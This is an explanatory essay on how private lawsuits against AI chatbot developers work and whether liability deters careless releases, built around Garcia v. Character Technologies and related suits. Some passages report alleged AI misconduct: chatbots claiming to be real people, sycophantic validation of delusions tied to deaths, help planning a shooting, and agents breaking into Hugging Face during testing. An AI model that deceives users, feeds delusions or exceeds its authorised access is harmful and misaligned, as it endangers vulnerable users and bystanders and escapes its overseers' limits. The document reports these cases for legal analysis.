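# How well private lawsuits can discipline very large AI developers

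## How a lawsuit is supposed to make an AI developer more careful

A private lawsuit is a claim that a person or organisation, rather than a government, brings in civil court against whoever they hold responsible for an injury. Since 2024, a growing number of people have brought such suits against the companies behind AI chatbots. Some legal scholars hope the suits will make these companies more careful as well as compensate the people who sue, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it.

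Using lawsuits as a backstop means relying on injured people, judges and juries to make a company pay for carelessness that no regulator stopped. The plaintiffs are typically bereaved families, authors and small organisations. The defendants are typically frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta) and smaller firms with their own chatbots.

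Nearly all of these cases are American, as is most of the research on how they end, so the legal terms and procedure used here are American. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, expect many of the same points to hold in other common law countries, such as the United Kingdom and Canada.

Megan Garcia brought one of the earliest suits in October 2024, when she sued Character Technologies in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The company runs Character.AI, an app on which people chat with AI versions of fictional characters and celebrities. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using it at 14 and died by suicide about ten months later, in February 2024. According to the court's summary in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), she alleged that her son became addicted within a couple of months, that the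 app did not check users' ages, and that many of its characters insisted they were real people. She also sued the company's two founders and their former employer, Google, which had agreed in August 2024 to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's language model.

In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle the case before it reached a jury, along with several other families' suits. Fortune (2026) found neither the settlement terms nor any admission of liability in the court filings.

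Most later plaintiffs resemble Garcia. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son. A few months later, the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. They allege that ChatGPT fed the paranoid delusions of her son, who killed her (Fortune, 2025). In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a schedule for tapering her medicine that they say ChatGPT designed (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Lawsuits have also become more frequent. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted five new private complaints against the company in one week that October, along with eight from state attorneys general.

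### From injury to judgment

A civil case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint in federal or state court. The complaint describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and requests a remedy. Federal courts can hear disputes that raise a question of federal law, or disputes between residents of different states if more than $75,000 is at stake. Most other private claims go to state courts, where the law is broadly similar but varies by state. Garcia sued in federal court, and the Raines sued in state court in San Francisco.

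The defendant usually starts by filing a motion to dismiss. To rule on it, the judge assumes that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and decides whether they would plausibly make the defendant liable. A plaintiff who loses at this stage loses without having seen any of the company's internal documents, which is why companies put so much work into the motion.

In Garcia's case, the defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech barred all her claims, and that the app was not a product. In May 2025, seven months after the suit began, the judge let most of the disputed claims proceed. The judge was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, so the defendants could raise the free speech argument again later.

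The defendants could not immediately appeal the judge's refusal to dismiss the case. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from a free-speech group that criticised the ruling, notes that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to such an appeal. They can ask for permission, but the judge in this case refused it in July 2025, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). This rule favours plaintiffs because once their case survives a motion to dismiss, it usually reaches the next stage before any appeals court can stop it.

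The next stage is discovery, in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and give testimony. Lawyers question witnesses under oath in depositions. Against an AI developer, the documents might include safety tests, internal warnings and the discussions that preceded a launch. Discovery is expensive, and it is often followed by another hurdle, summary judgment, in which a party asks the judge to decide the case without a trial, arguing that the facts are not really in dispute and the law clearly favours its side.

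The overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, through a judge's ruling or a settlement, according to the federal judiciary's website, U.S. Courts. Judges encourage settlement, and the parties can settle at any time, even while a jury is deliberating. Garcia's suit took about fifteen months from complaint to settlement. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the judge dismissed the suit when the parties told the court of their agreement, and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case for good cause.

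If a case reaches trial, the plaintiff has to convince the jury that the defendant is more likely than not responsible. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* defines "preponderance of the evidence", the civil standard of proof, this way. It is much easier to meet than the "beyond a reasonable doubt" standard of criminal trials. The jury then sets the damages. Either side may appeal, but the appeals court hears no witnesses and takes no new evidence. According to U.S. Courts, its judges check whether the proceedings were fair and whether the trial court applied the law correctly. An appeal gives a company that has lost another chance to win, and it usually means a longer wait for the family that sued.

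### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most of the claims in these suits are torts. A tort is a civil wrong, other than breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor at Touro, gives the examples of a car accident, a punch in the face, and a medical mistake. The injured person needs no prior agreement with whoever caused the injury, so tort law can cover people who were injured by an AI developer but never signed up for anything, as Adams's heirs say happened to her.

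Negligence is the most common basis for such a claim. A plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so, and thereby caused a real injury. In Garcia's case, the parties argued over whether there was a duty. American courts rarely hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide unless they had custody of that person, as a hospital does, and Garcia conceded that nobody at Character Technologies had physical custody of her son. But the judge found a duty under a Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, must take precautions against it. The judge reasoned that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app to the public.

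A woman suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's response that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Van der Merwe and colleagues think public warnings about misuse, from AI experts and the developers themselves, will make it harder for developers to call misuse unforeseeable. But they also describe foreseeability as a pliable concept, which judges sometimes read broadly or narrowly depending on whether liability seems fair to them.

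Courts judge whether a developer took reasonable care partly by what other developers do. If a developer breaks a safety statute, or skips a precaution that is standard among its competitors, a court will usually take that as strong evidence of negligence. Obeying the regulations is normally not a complete defence, so a safety practice that some developers adopt voluntarily can become the standard that a jury applies to the others a few years later.

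Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm whether or not it was careless. Courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that training a frontier model could conceivably join that list, but that judges are reluctant to lengthen it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful.

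Product liability, which covers defective designs and missing warnings, lies in between. Lawyers often call it strict, but in practice it mixes strict rules with rules that closely resemble negligence, in proportions that vary by state. It applies only to products, and in 2024 the most common answer from courts was that software is not a product unless it comes inside a physical object. The judge in Garcia's case ruled that ideas and expressions are not products, but that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from its design, such as the missing age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. OpenAI has not accepted that view for ChatGPT, which it describes as "a software-based service" in its filings in a group of coordinated California cases. The question matters less in the European Union, where a new directive makes it easier from December 2026 to claim for harm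 from defective commercial AI software.

A plaintiff who wins usually gets compensatory damages, which are meant to cover losses such as medical bills, lost wages, pain, and mental anguish. For pain and anguish, the jury has to estimate a dollar amount. In exceptional cases, the plaintiff also gets punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others. Weil says these require malice or recklessness, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. The Constitution also limits their size relative to the compensatory damages.

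### Why paying for harm should produce care

The economic case for liability starts from externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. When a developer sells access to a model, some of the risk falls on third parties. The price does not include that risk, so neither the developer nor the customer has a financial reason to reduce it. If the developer has to compensate anyone injured, it has a financial reason to reduce the risk, and it is in a position to do so.

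How much care should the developer then take? The standard answer comes from Judge Learned Hand, who in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947) had to decide whether a barge owner was negligent for leaving a barge unattended in New York Harbor, where it broke loose and sank. Hand compared three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). The owner was negligent if

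B < P × L

or in words, care is due when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $500 million loss. The expected harm is $5 million. A test that would remove the risk for $3 million is due, and one that would cost $8 million is not. (If a precaution only reduces the risk, the comparison is with the reduction.) The formula does not call for as much safety as possible, and some accidents will happen to firms that took all the care it requires.

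A firm that pays for all the harm it causes will choose the right level of care without anyone ordering it to. Suppose the firm spends x on care, and H(x) is the expected harm at that level of spending. The total cost to society is x + H(x), and the right level of care, x\*, minimizes this total. Under strict liability the firm pays for both its precautions and the harm, so its own cost is also x + H(x), and it minimizes that cost by choosing x\*.

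A negligence rule also leads the firm to spend x\*, because taking due care is cheaper than being negligent. A firm that spends x\* has taken due care and owes its victims nothing, so its total cost is x\*. A firm that spends less is negligent and must pay x + H(x), which is at least the minimum, x\* + H(x\*), and so never less than x\*.

Negligence and strict liability differ in ways that matter for AI. Under negligence, a court has to decide what due care was, in a field where experts disagree. Under strict liability, the firm works that out itself, using what it knows about its own systems. Negligence also doesn't make a careful firm pay for harm that occurs despite due care, so the firm has less reason to consider whether to go ahead at all. In Weil's comparison with driving, someone who must pay for any accident will drive more carefully and also skip unnecessary trips. The equivalent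 for a developer is to wait six months before releasing a system that it does not yet know how to make safe.

Neither argument depends on juries being accurate in every case. As Weil points out, a firm responds to the payment it expects when it takes the risk, so verdicts can be erratic as long as they are not too high or too low on average. But both arguments depend on victims suing, liable firms losing and awards covering the loss.

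### Expected liability

When those conditions fail, the firm expects to pay less than the harm it does. A simple formula keeps track of the shortfall:

**expected liability = harm × share of victims who sue × share of those who recover × fraction of the loss paid**

"Harm" is the total loss to all victims. "Recover" means getting money from the defendant, through a verdict or a settlement. Each of the other three terms is at most 1 and can be lower for ordinary reasons. If a criminal uses an AI tool to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, and so will never sue the developer. A victim who does sue may fail to prove which company's model caused the loss. A plaintiff who wins may still receive compensation for only part of the loss. Weil notes that American courts value a death without counting what life was worth to the person who died.

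Take a harm of $100 million. Suppose that one victim in ten sues, that half of those recover, and that they receive 80 per cent of their loss. (The numbers are for illustration and do not come from any study.) The firm expects to pay

$100 million × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = $4 million.

Now offer the firm a safeguard that costs $10 million and would cut the harm in half.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
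|---|---|---|
| Harm to victims | $100 million | $50 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $0 | $10 million |
| Total cost to society | $100 million | $60 million |
| Firm's expected liability | $4 million | $2 million |
| Total cost to the firm | $4 million | $12 million |

The safeguard prevents $50 million of harm and costs $10 million, so it easily passes Hand's test. But it saves the firm only $2 million in liability, so a firm that looks only at its own costs will skip it. The table assumes strict liability, but a negligence rule would not change that firm's choice. Even if every court agreed that leaving the safeguard out was negligent, installing it would save the firm at most the whole $4 million.

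To make the firm face the full $100 million, damages would have to be 25 times larger, since 1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 25. A smaller increase would be enough for this safeguard, because at five times the damages the firm would save exactly the $10 million that the safeguard costs. If the safeguard cost $40 million, it would still be worthwhile for society, but the firm would break even only at twenty times the damages. Only the full multiple of 25 would lead the firm to make the right decision in every such case.

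American courts cannot routinely use punitive damages for this purpose, though they seem well suited to it. Negligence alone does not justify them. A multiple of 25 would also mean $24 in punitive damages for every dollar of compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards far above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional.

The formula is rough. It treats all victims alike, but people with large losses are probably more likely to find a lawyer, and if so, the firm pays more than the number of people suing would suggest. It also ignores delay. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, many cases take several years or even decades to go from filing to final judgment, and a payment far in the future affects today's decisions less. Finally, the formula omits the firm's legal fees and any damage to its reputation, which can make even a weak suit something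 of a deterrent.

### Four ways a suit can discipline a firm

A lawsuit can change what a company does through payment, court orders, disclosure or new legal rules. The formula accounts only for payment.

A court can require the safeguard directly. The Raines' complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), asks for damages and an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. One stated aim of the suit is to "compel implementation of safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users". If a judge granted the injunction, the firm would have to install the safeguard whatever it cost, so the sums in the table would no longer matter. Getting an injunction is difficult, because a permanent one normally comes only after the plaintiff has won, and a preliminary one requires a separate hearing early in the case.

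Disclosure works through discovery, which can produce internal documents that show regulators, journalists and other victims what a company knew. The National Law Review suggests that in the chatbot cases these documents may also reveal which additional safeguards were feasible. That would help later plaintiffs prove negligence, and so raise the second share in the formula. But much of the material stays private, because depositions are not held in public and evidence that the parties exchange in discovery does not automatically become part of the trial record.

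New legal rules have the widest effect, because judges make most tort law by deciding cases. A ruling that an app can be a defective product helps people who had no part in the suit, and within a year lawyers were citing Garcia's case against other AI companies. But the ruling has limited authority. A trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and this one came at a stage when the judge had to assume the plaintiff's allegations were true. An appeals court could have strengthened the ruling or overturned it, but the parties settled first. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider this a general problem, because tort law can develop only as fast as cases reach judgment, and parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before then.

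## Which injuries ever reach a court

The share of victims who sue may well be the smallest of the shares in the formula for expected liability. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, by Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, describes three steps that must come before a lawsuit. A person has to perceive an injury (naming), hold someone responsible for it (blaming), and take the grievance to them (claiming). People can drop out at any step, often without deciding to.

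Garcia's family could easily have stopped at the second step. Garcia alleges in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) that Sewell's parents saw him withdraw and do worse at school, and took him to a therapist, who did not know he was using Character.AI and blamed social media for his problems. If he had recovered, his parents might still believe social media was the cause.

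### How few people claim

The best-known attempt to measure how many injuries lead to legal claims comes from hospitals. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) started from a random sample of 31,429 patients hospitalized in New York State in 1984. Reviewers used medical records to identify 280 patients injured by negligent care. The researchers then searched statewide data on malpractice claims and found that eight of the 280 had filed one. Weighted to represent the whole state, that is 1.53 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 3.2 per cent.

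The study also estimated that there were 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims across the state, or 7.6 injuries per claim. The share of victims who claimed was smaller than the roughly one in eight this ratio suggests, because most of the claims in the sample came from patients who, in the reviewers' judgment, had not suffered a negligent injury.

The worked example in the previous section assumed that one victim in ten sues. With the hospital figure instead, the firm that causes $100 million of harm expects to pay

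$100 million × 0.0153 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ $612,000,

and damages would have to be about 163 times larger, rather than 25 times, to make it face the whole loss.

That result is a warning about the order of magnitude and should not be treated as an estimate for AI. A patient under anaesthetic may never learn that the surgeon made a mistake, while a chatbot leaves a transcript that a family can read if they find it. The study also counted people rather than losses, and people with large losses are probably more likely to sue.

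Many claims were also filed where reviewers found no negligence. The Doctors Company's *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*, a critique from a malpractice insurer, points out that the reviewers found no medical injury behind 26 of the sample's 51 claims, and malpractice behind only nine. The insurer has an obvious interest in saying so, and reviewers who work from records can miss things. Still, the point matters for deterrence, because a safeguard saves a firm money only if careful firms pay less than careless ones. If firms are sued more or less regardless of care, they have little reason to be careful, even though they pay.

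### Cases a lawyer cannot afford to take

Someone who decides to make a claim usually needs a lawyer, and few individuals can pay one by the hour to sue a frontier developer. The usual solution is a contingency fee, in which the lawyer takes a share of the recovery and gets nothing if the case is lost. This lets people without money sue, but the lawyer then has to treat each case as an investment.

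Suppose a chatbot gives a user dangerously wrong advice about medication, and the user spends weeks in hospital but recovers. The damages would be $400,000, the chance of winning is one in two, and the lawyer's share is one third. Preparing the case, with expert witnesses and months of work, costs the lawyer $150,000. (These numbers are again only for illustration.) The expected fee is

$400,000 × 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ $67,000,

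so the lawyer loses about $83,000 on average and turns the case down. There is nothing wrong with the claim. Its expected recovery is $200,000, more than it costs to bring, but only a third of that goes to the person who bears the cost. Even a certain win would bring in only $133,000.

At these odds, the case is worth taking once the damages reach $900,000. A death with $6 million at stake is well above that, which is presumably part of why suits over deaths are so prominent among the AI cases so far. If the chance of winning falls to one in four, the threshold doubles to $1.8 million. So a doubtful legal question can keep a claim out of court without any judge ruling on it. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the burden of proving carelessness also adds cost and uncertainty, which lowers what a plaintiff can get in a settlement and may deter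 the suit altogether.

Advocacy groups may be more willing than commercial law firms to take cases that are likely to be unprofitable. Bernard and Hendrix report that one such group, Tech Justice Law, had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI with partner lawyers before it filed four more in October 2026. But no advocacy group can take every case that commercial firms would reject as unprofitable.

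Other claims fail because negligence law gives people only narrow protection against purely financial loss or emotional distress. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, imagines a carelessly built AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, and a model that causes a child severe distress by talking to them in a highly sexualised way. Under existing negligence doctrine, the developer would owe no duty of care in either case. Ramakrishnan wants judges to extend the duty to cover conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. Product liability could also fill part of the gap, if models count as products.

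### Proving what the model did

A plaintiff with a serious injury and a willing lawyer still has to prove that the model caused the injury. This is hard in suicide cases because the person usually had other troubles. Sewell had been diagnosed with anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and his parents had taken away his phone a few days before he died. But Garcia alleged that Sewell exchanged messages with a chatbot character moments before he shot himself. That was enough for the judge, who had to accept the allegations as true, to let the case proceed, but a jury would have had to weigh the other explanations.

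Medical cases raise the problem in a different form. The epilepsy suit that Law360 reported involves a specific piece of advice, the tapering schedule. But the parents will presumably still have to show that their daughter followed it, and that she died because of the reduced dose and not from a seizure she would have had anyway.

A plaintiff may also have to prove that the product was defective. Since 1998, the guidance that American judges often follow has treated a design as defective roughly when its risks outweigh its usefulness, compared with a safer alternative. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, calls this a "risk-utility" framework. An engineer can point to the weak rung of a ladder, but National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that developers of language models may argue that no identifiable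 piece of programming produced the harmful output, so there is nothing to compare with an alternative.

Plaintiffs have found a reasonable way to avoid tracing a particular sentence through the network. They challenge choices that the company made and can describe, as Garcia did with the missing age checks. The plaintiffs in the coordinated California cases challenge what they call ChatGPT's "sycophantic design". They allege that OpenAI built it to please and validate users, including users with delusions.

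Courts could also infer fault from how a system behaves. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel, told Axios that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably conclude that something was wrong with it without inspecting the data. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for AI, which would let a plaintiff reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model has clearly malfunctioned. He also thinks that in egregious cases plaintiffs will probably find enough evidence in discovery anyway, and cites Garcia's success against the motion to dismiss as an early sign. On that view, opacity mainly makes lawsuits more expensive, which matters most for middling claims that were already barely worth taking for a contingency-fee lawyer.

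The red-light comparison has limits, though. Everyone agrees what a car should do at a red light. It is less obvious what a chatbot should do when a user who claims to be writing a novel asks about methods of suicide. (One escape route is closed in California, where a 2025 statute stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously.)

### Whether a chatbot is a product

In Garcia's case, the judge treated the app as a product only where the claims arose from its design. Much of the harm seemed to come from content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, but the judge wrote that "these harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*).

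Lawyers disagree about how much this ruling decided. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* reports it as a finding that the app is a product, within that limit. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which advises companies, describes the question as still open when the case settled. Both readings are defensible because the judge applied product law only to decide whether the claims could go forward.

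In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argues that the distinction makes no sense because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and a chatbot produces words. This seems right about some features and wrong about others. A missing age check is a defect whatever the characters talk about. A tendency to agree with the user is much harder to separate from the content of the conversation, and the California cases rely heavily on that tendency.

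No higher court has resolved whether software is a product or a service, and Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly decided it. In October 2026, OpenAI was arguing in a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product at all, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If a court accepts OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a service, a plaintiff would lose the product liability claim but could still sue for negligence, which applies to services too but is harder to prove. National Law Review therefore overstates the effect of such a ruling when it expects the answer to be "dispositive".

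The Garcia ruling also let claims proceed against Google, which did not run Character.AI. This part of the ruling has had less attention but may matter more to frontier developers. The judge allowed Garcia to pursue Google as a component maker because she alleged that Google had contributed technology to the model and substantially helped integrate it into the app. The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the harm. That claim requires actual knowledge, and Garcia relied on internal Google reports about the dangers of an earlier model, LaMDA. Google's cloud services counted as substantial help because they were tailored to Character Technologies and not offered to the general public.

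Goldman reads this as a threat to any company that supplies a model for others to build on, but warns that the evidence could look quite different after discovery. For instance, Google may have fixed the problems its staff reported. Still, if other judges follow the ruling, a developer could not escape liability simply by leaving the consumer app to a smaller firm.

### Section 230 and free speech

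Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, has stopped many lawsuits against internet companies. It prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of content that someone else provided. If one user defames another on a social network, the victim can generally sue the user but not the network.

The Section 230 defence fits a chatbot's answer badly, because the company's own model composes the answer. National Law Review thinks the defence is highly unlikely to succeed for AI developers. Rulings against social media companies also suggest it will fail, even though those companies do host other people's content. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge again rejected the defence in November 2025 and sent three cases over harm to young users' mental health towards trial. The following March, a jury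 found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case discussed in SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. If Section 230 does not protect the design of a feed made of other people's videos, it is hard to see how it would protect the design of a machine that writes the words itself. An appeals court could still disagree about the social media cases, which would weaken the comparison.

Free speech is a more serious obstacle, partly because Congress cannot remove it by amending a statute. In Garcia's case, the defendants relied mainly on users' right to receive what the chatbot produces, rather than on their own right to speak. The judge agreed that a company may assert its customers' rights, and compared Character Technologies to a beer seller that the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young men who could not buy from it.

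But the defendants also had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. They compared it to video games and social media, which the Supreme Court has protected. The judge found the comparison underdeveloped and wanted to know how a chatbot resembled those things, since a resemblance alone would not decide the question. In the video game case, the Supreme Court had pointed to features that communicate ideas, such as characters, plot and dialogue.

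Goldman thinks it is plainly wrong to say that a chatbot's sentences are not speech, because words strung together are speech by definition and the only real question is whose. Goldman also faults the judge for ignoring *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive, partly because successful expression is engaging. It would be surprising if every appeals court agreed that a chatbot's sentences are not speech. Plaintiffs could still win if courts decided they are, since defamation is speech and people can sue over it. In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

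Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports on another pending case, in Florida, where the widow of a man who died in the Florida State University shooting has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, a claim that concerns what the chatbot said much more than how the app was designed.

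### When someone else does the harm

The Florida cases also raise the problem of misuse. Courts are often reluctant to make one party pay for another's deliberate crime, and OpenAI argues that it is not liable when a criminal uses factual information its chatbot supplied. This argument is partly about causation, since ChatGPT may have made no difference if the gunman could have found the same facts in a library.

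One victim's family has brought an unusual claim against OpenAI, for negligent entrustment, according to National Law Review. That tort normally covers someone who gives a dangerous thing, such as a car, to a person plainly unfit to have it. The claim shifts the argument from whether the information was public to what OpenAI knew or should have known about this user.

The killing of Suzanne Adams by her son looks like a better case for plaintiffs. The suits allege that ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him, and one alleges that it convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. If a jury believes that, the model supplied his motive, not just information he could have found in a library. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause one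 of these suits while a parallel case continued in state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows that the ruling concerned the overlap between the two cases, so it does not establish that the misuse defence will fail.

AI agents, which act on computer systems instead of only producing text, make it harder to identify the wrongdoer. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that under the federal hacking law a person, not an AI agent, is the one "accessing" a computer. Techdirt comments that the hard part is identifying that person. The ruling interprets one statute, and tort law may well divide responsibility differently. In some cases, though, there is no outside misuser to blame. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 during the company's own testing,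 without any customer having asked them to.

### Claims that go to arbitration instead

Even a user with a good claim on every one of these points may never see a judge if their contract has an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator. Arbitration has no jury, usually much less discovery, and almost no right of appeal. Companies often add a class waiver, in which customers give up the right to sue as a group. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal law overrides state rules that would strike down such waivers as unfair.

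OpenAI's 2025 terms for American consumers required arbitration and waived class actions, though new users had 30 days to opt out. That year, Anthropic's consumer terms and Google's general terms sent disputes to courts in California. Companies can rewrite such terms whenever they like, so this difference may not last. For a small loss, the class waiver matters more than the choice of forum. No lawyer will arbitrate over a $20 subscription, so without a class action there may be no practical way to claim.

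Arbitration may favour companies that use it repeatedly. The labour scholar Alexander Colvin examined 3,945 employment cases that the American Arbitration Association handled between 2003 and 2007, of which 1,213 ended in an award. Employees won 21.4 per cent of those, with a rate of about 32 per cent against employers that appeared only once in the data and about 17 per cent against employers that appeared repeatedly. That gap need not mean bias, since large employers have better lawyers and may settle the cases they would lose. It is more troubling that employees also did worse when the same arbitrator had more than one case with the same employer.

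David Horton and Andrea Cann Chandrasekher studied 4,839 consumer claims filed with the same association between 2009 and 2013. They too found that the companies that arbitrated most did better, although some plaintiffs' lawyers had become repeat players themselves by filing many similar claims against one company.

Neither study can fully separate the arbitrator's leanings from the strength of the cases. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru came closer by studying roughly 9,000 disputes between investors and securities firms. In these disputes, both sides receive a randomly generated list of arbitrators and strike out those they do not want. Arbitrators with an industry-friendly record were 40 per cent more likely to be chosen than consumer-friendly ones. Because the list was random, the natural explanation is that firms know the arbitrators' records and most customers do not. An AI company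 that arbitrates often could gain the same advantage.

Defenders of arbitration reply that it is quicker and cheaper than court, and Colvin's data partly support them. Cases that went to an award took about a year on average, and in 97 per cent of them the employer paid all the arbitration fees beyond a small filing charge. A cheap hearing could be better than no hearing for someone with a $400,000 claim that no contingency-fee lawyer would take to court.

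Those fees can also hurt the company when many people file claims at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with more than 5,000 couriers, as its own arbitration clause required. The fees were about $1,900 for each courier, or more than $9.5 million before anyone had argued a case. Companies have since changed their terms to limit such fees. OpenAI's 2025 terms, for example, provided for grouping similar claims from the same lawyers into batches of up to 50, with a single set of fees for each batch.

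An arbitration clause may not protect a developer's business partners. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that in September 2026 Microsoft failed to force ChatGPT users into arbitration over claims that it had restricted OpenAI's choice of cloud computing, although the judge threw out their antitrust claim. Children can usually cancel contracts they have signed, and states differ on whether a dead user's agreement binds the family that sues over the death.

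Bystanders have the freest access to a court because they never agreed to a developer's terms of service. No such agreement stands between OpenAI and the estate of Suzanne Adams, or the families of the people shot in Florida. But bystanders are also the plaintiffs who have to persuade the court that a developer should pay for what one of its users did.

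## Do wealthy and experienced litigants win more often?

A family whose claim reaches a judge is usually suing for the first time, against a company that may have many similar cases open. The best-known account of why this matters is Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), which argues that frequent litigants have an advantage over occasional ones even when the judge is neutral.

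### Repeat players and one-shotters

A repeat player, in Galanter's sense, litigates similar cases again and again, has little at stake in any one of them, and can plan for the long run. Insurance companies are a typical example. A one-shotter, such as someone injured in a car accident, rarely goes to court and cares mainly about the result of the case at hand. One-shotters' claims also tend to be either too large for them to risk comfortably, such as a family's suit over a death, or too small to justify the cost of enforcing them, such as a customer's claim over a subscription.

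A frontier developer closely fits the description of a repeat player. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). A $10 million verdict would be about 0.001% of that.

Galanter distinguished experience from wealth. A homeless alcoholic whom the police keep arresting is in court more often than most companies but gains almost nothing from it, and a rich person accused of a crime may be a complete novice. Galanter argued that most American repeat players are also larger and richer than most one-shotters, and that the two advantages reinforce each other.

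### What practice could do for a developer

Galanter listed nine advantages and described the whole essay as speculative. They apply to AI developers to very different degrees.

Some of the advantages of repeat players begin before anyone is injured. Repeat players know from past cases what the next one will look like, so they can write contracts and keep records with it in mind. OpenAI's arbitration clause, for example, groups similar claims into batches, which guards against the kind of mass filing that DoorDash faced. Repeat players also have specialists on hand and low start-up costs. Once OpenAI's lawyers have written a brief arguing that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, they can quickly adapt it for the next suit. A family's lawyer may be writing the opposing brief for the first time.

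Galanter also thought that repeat players benefit from friendly relations with court staff. The evidence came from a small claims court where the clerk scheduled cases to suit the heaviest users and tended to believe the creditors he knew over debtors he didn't. This advantage is probably the least important of the nine for AI cases. Federal judges do not depend on OpenAI to schedule their cases, and when one judge handles a large group of cases, the judge gets to know the plaintiffs' lawyers too.

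In bargaining, a repeat player has a reputation to protect, which makes its threats believable. If a developer is known for never paying weak claims, people with weak claims will expect nothing. But Galanter noted that one-shotters can fight as hard as they like without fear of reprisal, because they will not meet the company again. A bereaved parent who wants a public trial more than money, for example, can make a very convincing threat to go to trial.

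Repeat players can also average their risk over many cases. A developer that faces 100 similar suits, each with an even chance of costing it $10 million, expects to pay $500 million. If the cases are independent, the total will very probably be within $100 million of that. A family that brings one of those suits gets $10 million or nothing, so it has a reason to accept a safe sum below the $5 million that its claim is worth on average. The developer has no similar reason to offer more than $5 million.

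The outcomes of AI cases are linked, though. If an appeals court decided that ChatGPT is a product, many of those 100 suits would become stronger at once. As long as the main legal questions are open, the developer is also taking a risk, and it has much more money at stake than the family does.

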